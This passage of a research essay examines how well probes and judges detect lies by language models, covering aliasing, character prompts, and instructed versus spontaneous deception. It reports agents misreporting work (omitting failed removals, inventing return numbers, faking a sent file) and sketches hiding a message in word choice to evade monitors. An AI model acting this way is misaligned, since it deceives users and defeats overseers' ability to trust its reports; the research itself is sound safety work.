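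A linear probe may fail to detect lies even if the activations encode both the report and the belief. Let the report be 1 if it claims success and 0 if it doesn't, and define the belief the same way. A linear probe computes a × report + b × belief. The two lies, where the report and belief differ, score a and b, and the two honest reports score 0 and a + b. Both pairs add up to a + b, so the probe can't score both lies above both honest reports. It can succeed only if the activations also contain a feature for whether the report and the belief match.

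In a patching study, researchers can control what the agent believes by choosing what it sees. They could measure how often the agent claims success after a failed deletion and how often it reports failure after a successful one, then average the two rates. Suppose these rates are 0.6 and 0.3, and patching an attention head changes them to 0.5 and 0.4. The average stays at 0.45 because the patch only makes the agent report failure more often in both cases. Researchers who tested only failed deletions would wrongly conclude that the patch reduces lying.

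A patch can also change what the agent believes. If the patch makes the agent lose track of the failed deletion, its false report becomes an honest mistake, but a score based on the report's meaning stays the same. The researchers could check for this by asking the patched model what the mail service returned.

### When truth and compliance have the same labels

A probe reads activations, so it could in principle detect the belief behind a report. But its training data may not show whether it has learned to detect the truth or the answer that the model is supposed to give. Jayabahu studied this problem with the secret-bit game, in which a model should lie only to rivals. In the main version, the prompt assigns a random letter to each value. If K stands for 1, L stands for 0 and the secret bit is 1, the labels are:

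| Listener | True bit | Prescribed answer | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | K |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | L |

The problem arises in three steps:

1. The researcher trains a truth probe on conversations with allies, using the true bit as the label.
2. The prescribed answer to an ally is always the true bit. A probe for the prescribed answer would therefore have the same labels, and training would produce the same probe.
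3. In conversations with rivals, the two labels are always opposite. If the probe ranks these conversations well by the prescribed answer, it must rank them badly by the truth. The two AUROCs add up to exactly 1.

Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In one experiment, Gemma 2 9B learned through rewards to deceive rivals and lied to them every time. At the final layer, the probe trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals recovered the true bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000, so the 0.006 doesn't mean that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

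Sensitivity to wording can't easily explain the failure. The letters changed at random, so the first probe couldn't have learned to rely on a particular letter. It still ranked the conversations with rivals almost perfectly in reverse.

Aliasing doesn't always reverse a probe. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and the probes trained on allies predicted the truth with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. The training labels allow either outcome.

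The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its improvement came from separating the labels. Training this probe also required labelled conversations with rivals, and such conversations may not exist for a model that nobody has caught lying.

Since the prompt stated the secret bit, the second probe may have read a stored copy of it. Jayabahu tried a version where the model had to compare two numbers to work out the bit. The probe was at chance through layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, which suggests it read something the model had computed. But no model lied reliably in this version. Steering Gemma along the probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful, so the model may not use that direction to choose its answer.

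### Models that play a character

Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether lie detectors' outputs depend on the facts or on the character a model is playing. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, which answered questions correctly as an ordinary assistant and incorrectly as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from *1984*.

They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently says, even if it fitted the character the model was playing, because users get the same false information either way. Under the usual definition, a model that plays a flat-earther on request isn't necessarily lying.

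The table shows AUROCs for eight earlier probes and a new one on Llama 3.3 70B. In the "Own prompt" test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe can succeed by recognising the character's prompt. In the "Character prompt" test, both answers follow the character's prompt. The compliance test uses questions such as "What is 7+6?" and requires answers in square brackets. It pairs a correct answer that breaks this rule, "(13)", with a wrong answer that follows it, "[11]".

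| What the probe learned from | Own prompt | Character prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
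| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Seven of the eight earlier probes rated the wrong answer in square brackets as more truthful than the correct one in round brackets. The eighth did well on compliance but mostly ranked answers in reverse in the first test. Some of the other failures came from the format of the training data. When von Klinski and colleagues put the true and false statements into a chat format, the AUROCs in the first two tests rose to about 0.9, but the compliance result was still only 0.105.

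The likely explanation is a weaker form of Jayabahu's aliasing, in which truth and compliance often coincide in the training data. The remedy is also similar, since the new probe's training data include questions for which the system prompt requires the wrong answer. Its perfect result on compliance is therefore unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 with the character prompt is better evidence, because the probe had not trained on these characters.

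Compliance can't explain every failure. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the compliance test and two similar tests, but had an AUROC of only 0.171 with the character prompt. The probe may detect whether an answer fits the character the model is playing. A flat-earther, for example, would be lying if they said the Earth is round. The low AUROC shows that the probe doesn't track the assistant's usual beliefs, but it may still detect lies.

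### Instructed and spontaneous lies

Researchers often tell models to lie to get labelled examples easily, but models may lie much less often when nobody tells them to. In one setting of *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash lied 9% of the time when it only had an incentive and 88% when it had instructions to lie. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were 53% and 86%. The instructions came with a deceptive role and worked examples, so the increase isn't due to the request alone.

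A detector that works on instructed lies may miss spontaneous ones. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained probes on conversations in which an assistant has damaging information. The overall AUROC was 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter one. But only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive test responses were spontaneous, and only 122 of the larger model's 2,928.

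Deceptive responses scored higher than truthful responses to the same prompt 90% to 100% of the time for instructed lies and 53% to 72% of the time for spontaneous lies, where the rate depended on the model and the probe's training data. At the threshold in use, the detector flagged only 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies (about 24 responses) and 2% of the larger model's (about 2 responses).

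Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the spontaneous lies were subtle, with many relying on omission, euphemism or invented details. In one pair, both responses disclose that shipments containing explosives passed through undetected, and the detector scored both 0.09. In another, the truthful and the deceptive response give different dates and places for the same security breach. At least one response must contain invented details, possibly the one labelled truthful. The low detection rates therefore partly reflect doubtful labels.

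*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) found much better transfer in Llama 3.1 70B. Probes trained on instructed deception had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous deception, and 0.999 in the other direction. The spontaneous lies came from scenarios that gave the model an incentive to deceive, and a judge had filtered the responses, so these lies were probably more obvious. The 0.918 was also the best result across several choices of tokens. A probe that had to identify the type of lie did much worse, correctly labelling only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions. So spontaneous lies can be detectable, but good results on instructed lies don't guarantee it.

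Some deceptive responses contain no false statement. In *AgentDecept*, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add some songs on Spotify and remove others. The agent added the songs but gave up on the removals after a notice that its future eligibility was at risk. It then marked the task complete and reported only the additions. The same report would have been honest if the user had asked only for additions. A judge can't recognise this omission without seeing the request and the record of the agent's actions.

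### Labels based on what a model believes

Researchers need evidence of what a model believes before they can label its statement a lie. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarises a behavioural test proposed by Ward and colleagues. Under this test, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would act differently if it observed the claim to be false. For the email agent, researchers could change the mail service's response and see whether the agent tries the deletion again. If the agent does the same thing whichever response it gets, its behaviour doesn't reveal what it believes.

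Models trained to make false statements are harder to judge. Cooney and colleagues explain that a model trained to say the sky is green may have come to believe it or may just repeat it as a reflex. They examined seven families of such models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a similar concern and advises checking whether a belief persists across contexts. Verifying a hidden belief is also itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can build these tests only from lies they can already detect in some way.

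Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something and kept only responses whose written reasoning showed the relevant belief. One model assumed the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when it translated the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest responses left unflagged, so guessing scores 0.5. For the probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, it fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models. The probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem was the threshold. A judge that could read the models' reasoning reached 0.82, but the selection of responses had favoured lies that show up in the reasoning.

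Cooney and colleagues also found a discrepancy in how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' code set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the share of lies detected at a 1% false positive rate from at least 96% to 73%.

One test in *Telling FIBS* gives more encouraging results. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions from MMLU and kept those for which the model chose the same option ten times out of ten, taking that option as the model's belief. They then added a hint, presented as an answer key, that pushed the model towards another option, and sampled up to 16 answers. For each question, they paired an answer that matched the belief with one that didn't, which gave them 197 to 601 pairs per model.

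The follow-up question was "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" A "Yes" is false if the model switched its answer and true if it didn't. One of the more complex probes, a small transformer that reads several layers and tokens, had an AUROC close to 1 for Qwen 3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters. With a threshold meant to give 5% false positives, this probe detected 53% to 97% of the lies in these and three other large models, and flagged 0% to 7% of honest replies. In the smallest models, it flagged many more honest replies.

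The probe had little advantage over asking the larger models directly, because the token-exact score that compares admitting with denying also had an AUROC close to 1. The test also leaves some doubt about what the detectors measure. An answer key is a good reason to switch answers, so the new answer may be sincere. The follow-up avoids part of this problem because it is about what caused the answer, not whether the answer is right. But both answers in a pair came from the same hinted prompt, so a detector might only check whether the answer matches the hint, without using any information about belief.

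### When the exact words matter

A judge can treat two texts as equivalent even when a small difference between them matters for safety. In a conversation from Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, a delivery to a refugee shelter contained only 60% of the promised food. The truthful response reported this figure. The deceptive one also admitted a 40% shortfall, but claimed that the programme was "meeting 82% of our commitments". A judge that checks only whether the response discloses the shortfall would rate the two the same.

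But judges can also be too strict about exact numbers. In another conversation, a delivery route had a 35% risk of militant checkpoints, and the model called the risk "extremely high" without giving the number. One version of the judge labelled this response deceptive, while a human annotator considered it truthful because it disclosed the danger.

Identifiers and files leave less room for interpretation. In *AgentDecept*, GLM 5.3 FlashX failed to return an Amazon order, then invented return identifiers and reported success. A report with an invented return number could easily pass as a paraphrase of one with a real number, but the invented number is useless to the customer. Another agent couldn't forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It wrote a text file, gave it the original filename and told the user it had sent the label. This agent got a higher task-completion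 score than one that reported the problem.

Code raises the same issue. The conditions `if user.is_admin` and `if user.is_admin or debug` both fit the summary "checks for administrator rights", but the second lets anyone in when debug mode is on. Running the code or comparing the exact text would reveal the difference, but a judge that compares summaries would miss it.

A model could also hide a message in its choice of words. Suppose it has two equally natural ways to deny a claim, and it says "No" when a secret bit is 0 and "False" when it is 1. Each denial would carry one bit, so twenty denials could pick out one of about a million messages. The logit difference between the two words would change with the bit, but the probability of a denial would not.

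### What each kind of score can capture

| What the researcher wants to detect | Token-exact score | Meaning-level score | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false claim in any wording | Only in the wordings it covers | Yes | The facts |
| A wrong figure, identifier or line of code | Yes | Only if the judge checks that detail | The correct version |
| A message hidden in word choice | Yes | No | Runs with different messages |
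| Omission of a known fact | Poorly | Yes, if the judge has the context | The request and a record of events |
| Belief that the claim is false | Not from one output | Not from one output | Activations or behaviour in other contexts |
| Whether the model is playing a part | Not from the output alone | Not from the output alone | The rest of the conversation |

Both kinds of score can provide evidence of belief if researchers compare outputs from different contexts. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared option letters with and without a hint, so matching exact tokens was enough. Von Klinski and colleagues compared full sentences with and without a character, so they had to judge meaning. To test the email agent, researchers could use a judge to identify what it claims, exact matching to check any identifiers, and the mail service's log to find out what it saw. They would also need to change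 the service's response to check whether the agent's behaviour depends on what it saw.
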